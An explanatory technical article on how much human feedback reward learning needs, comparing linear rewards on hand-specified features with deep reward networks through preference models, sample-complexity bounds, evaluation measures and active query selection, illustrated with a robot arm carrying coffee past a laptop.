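# How much human feedback reward learning needs with hand-specified features and with learned ones

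## Reward learners, features and the forms of human feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or other program infers what a person wants from that person's behaviour and judgements. The person might show the robot how to do a job, pick the better of two attempts, or push the robot's arm onto a different path. The program uses this evidence to build a reward function, a rule that scores states or whole motions by how well they match what the person wants. The robot then plans or practises until it finds behaviour that scores highly.

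The usual alternative is for an engineer to write the reward function directly, and engineers often get it wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early because quitting spared them a penalty. Learning the reward from people avoids some of these mistakes but takes up their time. How much time it takes depends heavily on what the learner starts with. In older systems, a designer picks a few measurable aspects of the task and the system learns only how much each one matters. Most recent systems use a neural network to learn which aspects matter as well as how much.

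### A cup, a laptop and 27 numbers

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which a seven-jointed robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop that the person watching wants to keep safe. The raw state is the unprocessed description of the world at each moment. In these experiments it is 27 numbers, the x, y and z coordinates of the arm's joints and of the objects around it, with the orientation of the hand recorded alongside. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to the end, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

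A feature is a number computed from the state that stands for one aspect of the task. Three will do for the cup:

- Height: how far the hand is above the table.
- Tilt: zero when the cup points straight up, larger as it tips.
- Laptop: 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance from hand to laptop, cut off at zero. It peaks when the cup is directly over the laptop and vanishes once the cup is 30 centimetres away.

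If a designer chooses and programs these before collecting any feedback, they are hand-specified features. The simplest reward function built on them is a linear reward:

R = w · Φ(trajectory)

Φ(trajectory) is a list of three totals, one per feature, each summed over every state the arm passes through. The reward is the weighted sum of these totals, and the learner only has to find the three weights, which make up the vector w.

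In this example, a person wants the cup low, level and away from the laptop. Their true weights are −1 for height, −2 for tilt and −1 for the laptop. The totals below are invented, but the arithmetic follows the real procedure.

| Trajectory | Height | Tilt | Laptop | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: round the front of the laptop, cup level | 6 | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| B: straight over the laptop, cup level | 5 | 1 | 3 | −10 |
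| C: round the back of the laptop, cup tipping | 6 | 2.5 | 0 | −11 |

A deep reward network is a neural network that needs no list of hand-specified features. It takes the raw state and outputs a reward for that state, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its states. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) argues for this design with the example of a robot arm that must attach a chair leg on a factory floor, a task for which nobody has programmed any features. The network has to learn its own features, and before training nothing in it corresponds to tilt or to laptops. It is also far bigger. The deep learner that Bobu and colleagues tested had two layers of 128 units, and a network of that shape with 27 inputs has about 20,000 adjustable weights, compared with three for the linear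 reward.

The two designs can be combined. Mehta and Losey point out that a designer can append known features to the raw state and feed both to the network, which makes the linear reward one of the many functions the network could learn. A neural network given only hand-specified features is more limited. It can combine them in complicated ways but, as Bobu and colleagues note, it cannot represent a preference about something the features leave out.

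How many human inputs does each kind of learner need before the robot behaves well, and which of the learner's errors shrink as it gets more inputs? Estimation error shrinks because it comes from having too little data, but approximation error remains however long the person keeps teaching, because the model cannot express the true reward.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

The three common forms of feedback are demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, often by guiding the robot's arm through the whole motion by hand. In a comparison, the person watches two trajectories or segments and picks the better one. In a correction, the person pushes the robot somewhere else while it is moving.

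*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts all of these into one framework. It treats each as a choice from a set of options, where the person tends to choose options with higher reward. The forms of feedback differ only in the set. In a comparison, the set is the two trajectories shown. In a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have performed. Nobody writes that set down, so the learner has to assume what it contains.

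For comparisons the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

β is the rationality coefficient. At zero the person answers at random, and as β grows the person picks the higher-reward option more reliably. In the table, A beats B by 2 points. With β = 1, the model's probability that the person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. With β = 0.1, it is 55%. These probabilities depend only on β times the gap between the two rewards, so doubling the person's weights and halving β would leave them unchanged. Comparisons alone cannot separate the two cases, and researchers commonly set β to 1.

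Demonstrations get the same treatment with a longer denominator. Under the Boltzmann model, also called the noisily rational model,

P(demonstrating A) = exp(β·R(A)) / Σ exp(β·R(trajectory)),

where the sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have shown. If A, B and C were the only ones, the chance of seeing A with β = 1 would be 1/(1 + e⁻² + e⁻³), about 84%. A real arm has infinitely many possible trajectories, so the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly, and Bobu and colleagues estimate it from samples.

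The program learns by looking for the reward function that makes the person's actual choices most probable under these formulas. A linear learner adjusts three weights to do this, and a deep network adjusts all 20,000. Both can use the same model of the person, in which case any difference in how much feedback they need comes from the reward function rather than from how the feedback is interpreted.

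Corrections take one more step, since a push at one instant is not a trajectory. Bobu and colleagues spread the push smoothly along the rest of the path to get a complete corrected trajectory, and then move the weights in the direction of the change in features:

new w = old w + α·[Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)]

Here α is a small step size. Suppose the arm is on route B and the person pushes it over to route A. Height goes up by 1, tilt doesn't change, and the laptop total drops by 3. With α = 0.1, the laptop weight correctly falls by 0.3, but the height weight also rises by 0.1, even though the person was only trying to protect the laptop. Bobu and colleagues deal with this by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. They rely on earlier evidence that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time.

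### How much each input tells the learner

Suppose the person never makes a mistake. Choosing A over B then rules out every set of weights that would score B higher. For a linear reward, these all lie on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. A and B have the same tilt, so the choice gives no information about the weight on tilt. A demonstration of A gives more information, because the person passed over B, C and every other route. Since A differs from C only in tilt, the learner can conclude that the person does not want the cup to tip. The demonstration doesn't show whether B is better than C, but one more comparison would.

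*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the weights of a two-feature linear reward in a small grid world. With five inputs of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights. With unlimited inputs, comparisons left the smallest set, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. Jeon and colleagues found a similar order when they let a learner choose which type of feedback to request. Demonstrations were more useful early, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

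The analysis by Larian and colleagues assumes a linear reward and a teacher who makes no errors, so it may not apply to a deep network taught by a person who makes mistakes. They also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can still leave the weights ambiguous. In the coffee case, if the laptop is always out of reach, no amount of teaching will reveal how much the person cares about it.

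A network that takes raw states as input learns less from the same demonstration. As Bobu and colleagues point out, someone who carries the cup around the laptop might simply like curved paths. Unlike the three-feature learner, the network can represent this explanation and many others, so it needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to rule them out.

Ten demonstrations also take more work than ten comparisons. A demonstration requires someone who can do the task, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often demonstrate behaviour they would not want from a machine. However, a comparison usually carries less information than a demonstration.

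### Counting inputs and judging the result

Sample efficiency is how few human inputs a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. A count of inputs is of little use without that level. Kaufmann and colleagues report data sets ranging from tens to millions of labels, but the tasks and standards of success differ, so this range is weak evidence about which learner is more efficient.

Studies also differ in who gives the answers. Many replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward. Researchers can then collect thousands of answers with little effort and check their results against the true reward. Some studies also use active queries, which are questions the learner selects because the answers should be informative. These can reduce the number of answers needed without any change to the reward model.

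Researchers judge a learned reward in four main ways.

The most direct measure is error against the true reward. Raw differences can mislead, because doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged in the cup task. Bobu and colleagues therefore rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1 over 10,000 test states before taking the mean squared error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more general measure, the EPIC distance, which removes differences that can never affect the best behaviour and then measures how closely the two rewards correlate. A small EPIC distance guarantees only a small loss in performance, provided the test covers the situations the robot will meet. Both measures require knowing the true reward, which is almost never known outside a benchmark.

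Measuring held-out comparison accuracy requires only human comparisons. The researcher sets some aside during training, then counts how often the learned reward ranks the preferred trajectory higher. A perfect score may be impossible because people disagree. In one text-summarisation project that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Regret is the true reward of the best trajectory minus the true reward of the trajectory the robot chose. If the robot takes route B, its regret is −8 − (−10) = 2. Larian and colleagues average a version of regret over environments that the learner never saw during teaching, which is a harder test than reusing the teaching environments.

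The last measure is the true return of the trained policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects. The researcher trains a policy on the learned reward, usually by trial and error, and scores it with the true one. This comes closest to what a user would see, but it doesn't separate failures in learning the reward from failures in training the policy. Gleave and colleagues warn that a perfectly good reward can score badly because the training procedure failed to optimise it.

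The four measures can disagree because the first two test the reward on states or pairs the researcher samples, while the last two depend on where the robot goes. A learner might, for example, settle on weights of −1, −1 and −3, which give too much weight to the laptop and too little to tilt. It ranks A first, then C, then B. One comparison in three is wrong, yet the robot takes route A and its regret is zero. If someone then blocks route A by putting a vase in front of the laptop, the robot takes C, going round the back and tipping the coffee, when the person would have preferred B, which keeps the cup level but passes over the laptop. Gleave and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences to show why good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of a good reward.

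Such mismatches also occur in experiments. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained simulated walking robots on learned rewards. The learned rewards for Ant, a four-legged robot, correlated closely with the true reward, but the resulting policy was mediocre. A humanoid reached near-expert performance on rewards that correlated less well.

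## How the feedback needed grows with the size of the reward model

A comparison has two possible answers, so it can supply at most one bit of information, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. This limit is enough to estimate roughly how many answers a learner needs without running an experiment.

Suppose each of d weights lies somewhere in a range of length 1, and the learner should place it in a band of width ε. Each weight then has 1/ε possible bands, which makes (1/ε)^d combinations in all. An ideal answer rules out half of the combinations that remain, so getting down to one takes about

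n = d · log₂(1/ε)

ideal answers. With four weights and ε = 0.05 there are 20 bands per weight and 160,000 combinations, and 17 answers or so will do. The three weights in the coffee example need about 13.

People sometimes choose the worse option, so each answer carries less than one bit. If the person picks the better option 88% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.47 bits, and learning the four weights takes at least 37 answers. At 55% reliability, an answer carries about 0.007 bits and the minimum rises to roughly 2,400 answers.

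Improving precision also takes more answers as the learner gets better. Once its weights are nearly right, the only pairs it still can't rank are near-ties, and under the Bradley-Terry model people choose between those almost at random. Halving the error takes one more answer per weight if the answers are ideal, but four times as many answers in total if they follow Bradley-Terry. This is why the theorems below contain 1/ε² where the bit count has log(1/ε).

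### Why counting a network's parameters misleads

The deep network in the coffee example has 20,225 parameters, so the same formula gives about 87,000 ideal answers. At ten seconds each, they would take a person about 240 hours.

Networks need far less feedback than the formula suggests. The formula gives the amount needed to determine every parameter, but the robot only needs a reward that ranks trajectories correctly, and an enormous number of parameter settings produce the same ranking. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, though accounting for such swaps removes only about 1,400 of the 87,000 bits. Most of the reduction comes from parameters that barely affect the ranking, such as the weights on an input that hardly varies during the task. Some training methods take advantage of this by estimating only a small subspace of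 the parameters.

Researchers use the term effective dimension for the number of directions in parameter space that the data can actually distinguish. For neural rewards learned from comparisons, *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) defines it as

d̃ = log det((κ/λ)·H + I)

H is a matrix describing how the network's output on the compared options responds to changes in its parameters. κ and λ are constants that come from the preference model and the strength of regularisation, and I is the identity matrix. The formula can be written as a sum in which each eigenvalue h of H contributes log(1 + κh/λ). If κ/λ is 1, and 20 eigenvalues are 100 while the other 20,205 are 0.001, the effective dimension is about 112. The analysis behind this definition assumes a very wide network, which behaves during training almost like a linear reward on fixed features, so the analysis is less reliable for a network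 with 128 units per layer.

Assuming that the reward changes smoothly also reduces the feedback needed. If holding the cup 10 centimetres from the laptop is bad, holding it 11 centimetres away is probably bad as well, and a learner that assumes so doesn't need separate feedback for each distance.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how badly the parameter count can misjudge the feedback needed. The researchers trained networks of between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 simulated comparisons, with a known reward that depended on 10 inputs. By the bit count, that many answers could fix fewer than 4,000 parameters. Regret fell and then rose again as the networks grew, but a broad range of sizes came close to the minimum. For their next experiment, the researchers chose a network with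 roughly 10,000 parameters.

### Guarantees for linear rewards

The oldest result concerns demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1. Their algorithm averages the expert's feature totals over m demonstrations, discounting later steps by a factor γ, and then looks for a policy with nearly the same totals. If the totals match, so does the reward, whatever the weights are. The robot can therefore do as well as the expert even if the algorithm never finds the expert's weights. To come within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

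m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a share of that maximum. For three features, a 5% loss and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 11,500 demonstrations.

That number is a poor guide for planning a study because it covers the worst case. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, a single two-minute demonstration was enough to reproduce each of five driving styles using 15 features. The growth with k is more useful. In a grid world with 64 features, where only about one in ten affected the reward, the learner needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers specified which ones mattered.

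Three years later, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* gave a bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of features, k. If the features can express the true reward and the other calculations are exact, the bound is 18/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ). Because its constant is larger, it is lower than the older bound only above nine features, and with three features it is three times as large. Syed and Schapire thought the tighter analysis would also apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which suggests that the older bound's factor of k came from the proof rather than the problem.

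For comparisons, the standard result is from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume a linear reward on d known features, limits on the size of features and weights, and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The learner picks the weights that make the answers most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

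error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here the error is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs the person compared. Reaching the same error with ten times as many features requires about ten times as many comparisons, and halving the error requires four times as many. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The constant C matters a great deal in practice because it contains the factor 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), where L limits the size of the features and B the size of the weights. Raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies that factor by 30 and the number of comparisons the guarantee requires by almost 900. When one option is vastly better than the other, everyone picks it, and their choices don't show how much better it is. Answers to near-ties are noisy, so the most useful comparisons lie between these two extremes.

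A designer who isn't sure which features matter might list every plausible one. Yao and colleagues show that this can require much less feedback than the square-root rule suggests. If only k of the d features have non-zero weights, the best achievable squared error falls from order d/n to order k·log(d/k)/n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerator drops from 1,000 to about 46. The method that achieves this searches every possible subset of features, which is impractical for long lists. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Its numerator is about 69 in this example, provided the compared options vary enough in the right directions. Both the 46 and the 69 leave out constants.

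### Guarantees for networks and other flexible rewards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cover linear rewards and networks with one theorem. The number of comparisons sufficient for a policy within ε of a chosen target is, up to logarithmic factors,

N = C² · κ² · log(𝒩/δ) / ε²

C measures how well the data cover the target policy's behaviour. κ, which is different from the κ in the effective dimension, plays a similar role to the exponential factor in the linear bound. 𝒩 is the bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of upper and lower limits, very close together, on the predicted probability of each choice, and 𝒩 is the smallest number of brackets needed for every reward function in the class to fit inside at least one.

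Like the naive version, log 𝒩 counts bits, but it counts them for the model's predictions instead of its parameters. For a linear reward, log 𝒩 is at most of order d·log(BR/ε), where B bounds the weights and R bounds the features. This is nearly the formula at the start of this section. For a network, two parameter settings that predict the same choices can share one pair.

Unfortunately it is hard to calculate a useful value of log 𝒩 for a real network. General-purpose bounds fall back on size. The bound that Luo and colleagues prove for a network's estimation error, for example, still grows with the square root of depth times parameters. They get a better result by assuming that the true reward is smooth and letting the network's depth increase with the data. If D is the number of inputs and s measures smoothness, the squared error shrinks roughly as

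N^(−s / (D + 2s))

For 27 inputs and s = 2, which roughly means that the reward's slope changes gradually, the exponent is 2/31. Halving the squared error would then take about 46,000 times as much data, compared with twice as much for a linear learner.

A robot's inputs do not fill all 27 dimensions. While the objects on the table stay put, the arm's seven joint angles determine all 27 numbers. If the rate depended on those seven angles instead, the factor would fall to about 45. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its D is the full number of inputs.

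Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study a much simpler structure. The reward depends on a single hidden feature, a weighted sum of the D inputs passed through an unknown curve, and a two-layer network must learn the weights. The number of samples it needs to start learning them grows as D^(p−1) or D, whichever is larger, where p depends on the shape of the curve. When p is 1 or 2, this is proportional to D. Refining the weights until the remaining error in their direction is ε takes on the order of D/ε² samples. Neither rate includes the number of units in the network.

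So the amount of feedback a network needs to find a feature can depend on the number of inputs, 27 in the coffee example, rather than the 20,225 parameters. However, the conditions here make the feature easier to find. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables, the curve is a polynomial with a ceiling, and the teacher supplies a noisy numerical reward for every sample, which is much more information than a person gives by choosing between two trajectories.

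### Error that more data removes, and error that it doesn't

Most of these guarantees assume that the model can express the true reward. A model with three hand-specified features often can't, so the learner has approximation error as well as estimation error. For comparisons, Luo and colleagues show that the shortfall in how well the learned reward explains people's choices is at most the approximation error plus twice the estimation error. The estimation error is the largest gap, over all rewards in the class, between the fit on the sample and the fit on unlimited data. The approximation error is the shortfall of the best reward in the class, and it doesn't depend on the sample size n.

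Syed and Schapire bound the second part using ε_R, the largest amount by which the best weighted sum of the features misses the true reward in any state. Their guarantee on the robot's return always allows a loss of at least 2ε_R/(1 − γ). If ε_R is 0.05, the guarantee still allows a loss of more than 10% of the maximum return after a million demonstrations. The actual loss may be smaller, for instance if the robot rarely visits the states where the features fit the true reward poorly.

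Enlarging a network can reduce its approximation error, but it raises the estimation error. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) quantifies this trade-off. With K adjustable components, D inputs, smoothness s and sample size n, approximation error is of order K^(−s/D) and estimation error is of order √(K/n). The best balance is K of order n^(D/(2s+D)), at which the total error falls at the rate n^(−s/(2s+D)). This result requires some extra labels besides comparisons, and the smaller of the two data sets limits the accuracy. A three-feature linear reward has no equivalent of K to increase, so only changing the features can lower its approximation error.

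Networks can also have some error that more feedback cannot remove. Suppose three people rank coffee routes A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function can reproduce that cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) separates this error from the error caused by poor features, and shows that it can persist even when the features preserve every distinction between the options.

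### An illustration: when does the network overtake?

The numbers here are invented, but the shape follows the theorems. Three hand-specified features give an error of b + c·√(3/n), where b is the approximation error. A network with an effective dimension of 300 and no approximation error gives c·√(300/n). With c = 0.5:

| Comparisons | Hand features, b = 0.05 | Hand features, b = 0.2 | Network |
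|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.287 | 0.866 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.227 | 0.274 |
| 1,500 | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.224 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.209 | 0.087 |
| 24,300 | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.056 |
| 100,000 | 0.053 | 0.203 | 0.027 |

The two errors are equal when n = c²(√300 − √3)²/b², or 243·c²/b². Good hand-specified features give a lower error than learned ones up to about 24,300 comparisons, and poor ones do so up to about 1,500.

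Which learner is more efficient also depends on the error the user will accept. With b = 0.05, hand features reach an error of 0.1 after 300 comparisons, while the network needs 7,500, or 25 times as many. The network can reach an error of 0.04 after about 47,000 comparisons, but hand features never can.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the assumptions. It is inversely proportional to the square of b, so doubling b divides it by four, and if the features are exactly right the network never catches up. Noisier answers raise the crossing point, from 24,300 comparisons to 97,200 when c = 1. It also grows almost in proportion to the effective dimension. The network overtakes after about 1,400 comparisons when the effective dimension is 30, and after about 281,000 when it is 3,000. Using the raw parameter count instead would give a prediction of about 2 million.

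Giving the network its own small error floor also changes the result considerably. If its error levels off at 0.03, the crossing moves to about 152,000, and if it levels off at 0.05 or more, there is no crossing.

The square-root rate is probably the most fragile assumption. However smooth the reward, the bound from Luo and colleagues never guarantees that a network's error (not squared) falls faster than n^(−1/4). A network that matched the table at 100 comparisons and then improved at that rate would need nearly 9 million to overtake the better features. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a real network may do much better.

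The designer can also add features. Suppose that going from three features to 30 cuts b from 0.05 to 0.01. With 100 comparisons, the longer list has a larger error than the short one (0.284 against 0.137). Its error becomes smaller than the short list's at about 2,200 comparisons and stays smaller than the network's until about 351,000.

The table measures error in the reward, while a user cares about regret. Luo and colleagues bound regret in terms of this error, and the bound depends on how clear people's preferences are. Without any assumption about clarity, regret is at most of the order of the squared error to the power 1/3. The power approaches 1 when the best option always wins clearly. Ignoring constants, the network's error of 0.087 at 10,000 comparisons gives an upper bound on regret of about 0.2 in the unclear case and below 0.01 in the clear one. In their simulations, regret also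 rose, and varied more from run to run, as they replaced more of the comparisons with near coin flips.

### What the bounds leave out

The bit count assumes that every question splits the remaining possibilities in half. The theorems for comparisons mostly assume instead that somebody collected the pairs in advance, without regard to what the learner knew. A learner that uses active queries will usually fall between these extremes, and the linear formula doesn't show how close the learner gets to the ideal.

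Coverage is a larger gap, because the linear bound limits error only on pairs like those the person compared. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options where the most probable weights lead to an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. The learner can overrate an option that rarely appears in the data, and the robot then chooses that option because it scores highest. They fix this by scoring each option at the low end of its plausible range, which makes regret shrink as 1/√n.

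Hand-specified features make coverage easier. A linear learner with three features needs data that vary in three directions, and it can then score a route it has never seen. Zhan and colleagues show that for a completely flexible reward, the data must cover whole trajectories, which is much harder than covering individual steps. In their construction, a twofold shortage of the right action at each step becomes a 1,024-fold shortage of the right trajectory after ten steps. They also prove that covering individual steps well isn't enough in general, because regret can remain however many comparisons the learner receives. A real network falls between these cases, because it generalises to unseen trajectories but less predictably than a weighted sum does.

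There is some evidence that coverage matters in experiments as well as in the theorems. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained linear rewards on fixed features from a language model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets, and tested them all on one of the four. Accuracy differed even though the number of comparisons was the same. The size of the learned reward gaps explained part of the difference, and a measure of how well the training comparisons connected the options in the test explained more. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses how the rule for choosing pairs alters both quantities. Two studies that report the same number of comparisons may therefore have given their learners quite different amounts of useful information.

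Who answers the questions also matters. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) prove an error bound for rewards meant to suit a whole population. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains no matter how many questions each rater answers. If people differ from one another as much as a single person's answers vary, going from one question per rater to infinitely many lowers the bound by less than 30%. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is smallest when each answer comes from a newly sampled rater. This doesn't affect a robot that serves one person, because that person can supply all the answers.

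Some kinds of feedback also carry more than one bit. A ranking of four trajectories has 24 possible outcomes and can supply up to 4.6 bits, while a ranking of seven can supply up to 12.3. Researchers often split a ranking of seven into its 21 pairs and train on those, but the pairs aren't independent, so counting them as 21 separate answers overstates the amount of data. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of large samples than splitting it into pairs.

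Numerical ratings carry even more information, but people use scales inconsistently. For example, someone might give lower ratings to every attempt in a cluttered kitchen, good or bad. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, show that a linear learner fitted directly to such ratings has an error term that more ratings do not remove. Subtracting the ratings of two attempts in the same kitchen cancels the bias, but it can make the estimate noisier when the attempts have similar features, so neither method is always better. The bias cancels only because it is the same for both attempts. If the designer forgot the laptop feature, and one attempt passes over the laptop while the other goes round it, subtraction does not remove the error caused by the missing feature.

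## Fitting weights to hand-specified features

A designer who wants a linear reward has some programming to do before anyone answers a question. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, worked with a simulated car that shares a road with one other vehicle, and gave it four features:

- Lane: the average of exp(−30·d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre.
- Speed: the average of (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed.
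- Heading: the average cosine of the angle between the car and the road.
- Other car: the average of exp(−7·x² − 3·y²), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances to the other car.

The constants in the features matter as well as the choice of features. The constant 30 makes the lane feature drop to half its maximum when the car is 0.15 units from the centre of the lane. With a constant of 3, it would drop to half at 0.48 units. The learner adjusts only the lane feature's weight, so more feedback cannot change the constant.

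The features also need a common scale. Bıyık and colleagues run the robot with random actions and rescale each feature to a variance of 1. Without this step, the choice of units can bias the learner before any feedback arrives. Suppose two distances vary equally in practice, but one is measured in centimetres and the other in metres. If both weights are positive and the learner considers every direction of the weight vector equally likely, it assigns a probability of 0.6%, rather than 50%, to the person caring more about the distance in metres. Getting back to even odds takes about seven bits of evidence, and so at least seven answers from the person.

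Next the designer sets a prior, which is the learner's belief about the weights before any feedback. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) considers only weight vectors of length 1 or less, since rescaling the weights doesn't change which trajectory is better. A designer who knows nothing else about the person can treat all these vectors as equally likely.

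### One answer, worked through

After each answer, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every candidate weight vector. It multiplies each probability by the chance, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an example with two features and three candidates, the person prefers A to B, and A's feature totals minus B's are (2, −1).

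| Candidate weights | Prior | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of choosing A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Dividing each of the three chances by their sum, 1.82, gives the posterior. It favors the first feature but doesn't rule anything out, because a person who only cares about the second feature would still pick A 27% of the time by mistake.

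A real learner has infinitely many candidates, and the posterior has no simple formula. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 sample weight vectors from it using adaptive Metropolis, a random-walk method. To make the sampling faster, they replace the Bradley-Terry chance with a cruder one that equals 1 when the weights agree with the answer and exp(−gap) when they don't. In the example this gives posteriors of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so (0, 1) is still the least likely candidate, but the two that agree with the person are now equally likely.

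When researchers know the true weights, they often measure progress by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learner's average estimate. If the true weights are (1, 0), the single answer above raises alignment from 0.71 to 0.88.

Alignment can understate how good the learned weights are when features are redundant. If the designer enters the same feature twice, weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give every trajectory the same reward, but their alignment is only 0.71. The robot behaves the same with either, and no comparison can distinguish them. Features that tend to move together, such as the average and final distance to a target, cause a milder version of the problem. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) therefore also tests how well the learned weights predict comparisons held back from training.

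### Choosing the next question

Many randomly chosen pairs of trajectories would teach the learner little. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) has the learner construct the pair expected to remove the most volume, meaning total probability before rescaling. In the worked example, answer A removes 39% of the volume and answer B would have removed 61%. Weighting each figure by the chance of that answer gives an expected removal of 48%. In a driving simulation, the paper's learner reached the desired reward faster than learners that chose questions passively or didn't construct their own.

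Bıyık and colleagues proved that this score reaches its maximum when a question shows the same trajectory twice. Each answer then has a 50% chance whatever the weights are, so the expected volume removed is half the total, even though the answer gives no information about the weights. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually stopped at some other question before finding the useless one.

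They recommend information gain instead:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidate weights. A question scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but the person would find the question easy to answer.

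The two scores disagree sharply for the three candidates above, starting from equal priors:

| Question | Feature difference | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| The pair in the worked example | (2, −1) | 0.48 | 0.21 bits |
| A pair with a stronger contrast | (4, −4) | 0.50 | 0.58 bits |

Near-identical pairs are also hard to compare. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask a person whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. The answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but nobody can give it reliably.

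Bıyık and colleagues tested both scores with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks and with 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen with each score, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The researchers didn't compare learned behaviour on the Fetch robot because planning its motions took too much computation.

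Letting people answer "about equal" also helps. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues simulated, a person comparing two equally good trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time. The option consistently reduced wrong answers, and it sped up learning even when the learner didn't know how large a difference had to be for the person to notice it.

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a threshold in bits to account for the person's time, and the robot stops when no question is expected to provide more information than its threshold. If every threshold is 0.3 bits, for example, the (4, −4) pair is worth asking about once but not twice, because the first answer reveals most of what the robot could learn from the pair and a second would add only 0.28 bits. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a learner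 that maximises information gain. The thresholds are hard to set because people don't naturally measure time in bits. Bıyık and colleagues tuned theirs on 100 simulated users.

### Why ask in batches?

Choosing questions one at a time keeps people waiting. In the simulations by Bıyık and Sadigh, finding the next question took between 79 and 189 seconds on average, depending on the task. Participants also raised speed as a problem when Palan, Landolfi and colleagues tested a method of this kind in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019).

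Bıyık and Sadigh choose ten questions together and update the weights after all ten answers. This cuts the time to between 4 and 6 seconds per question. For 70 questions about driving, the total wait falls from about 92 minutes to 6. Part of the gain comes from the batch methods picking from 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated in advance, while the slower method searches a continuous space.

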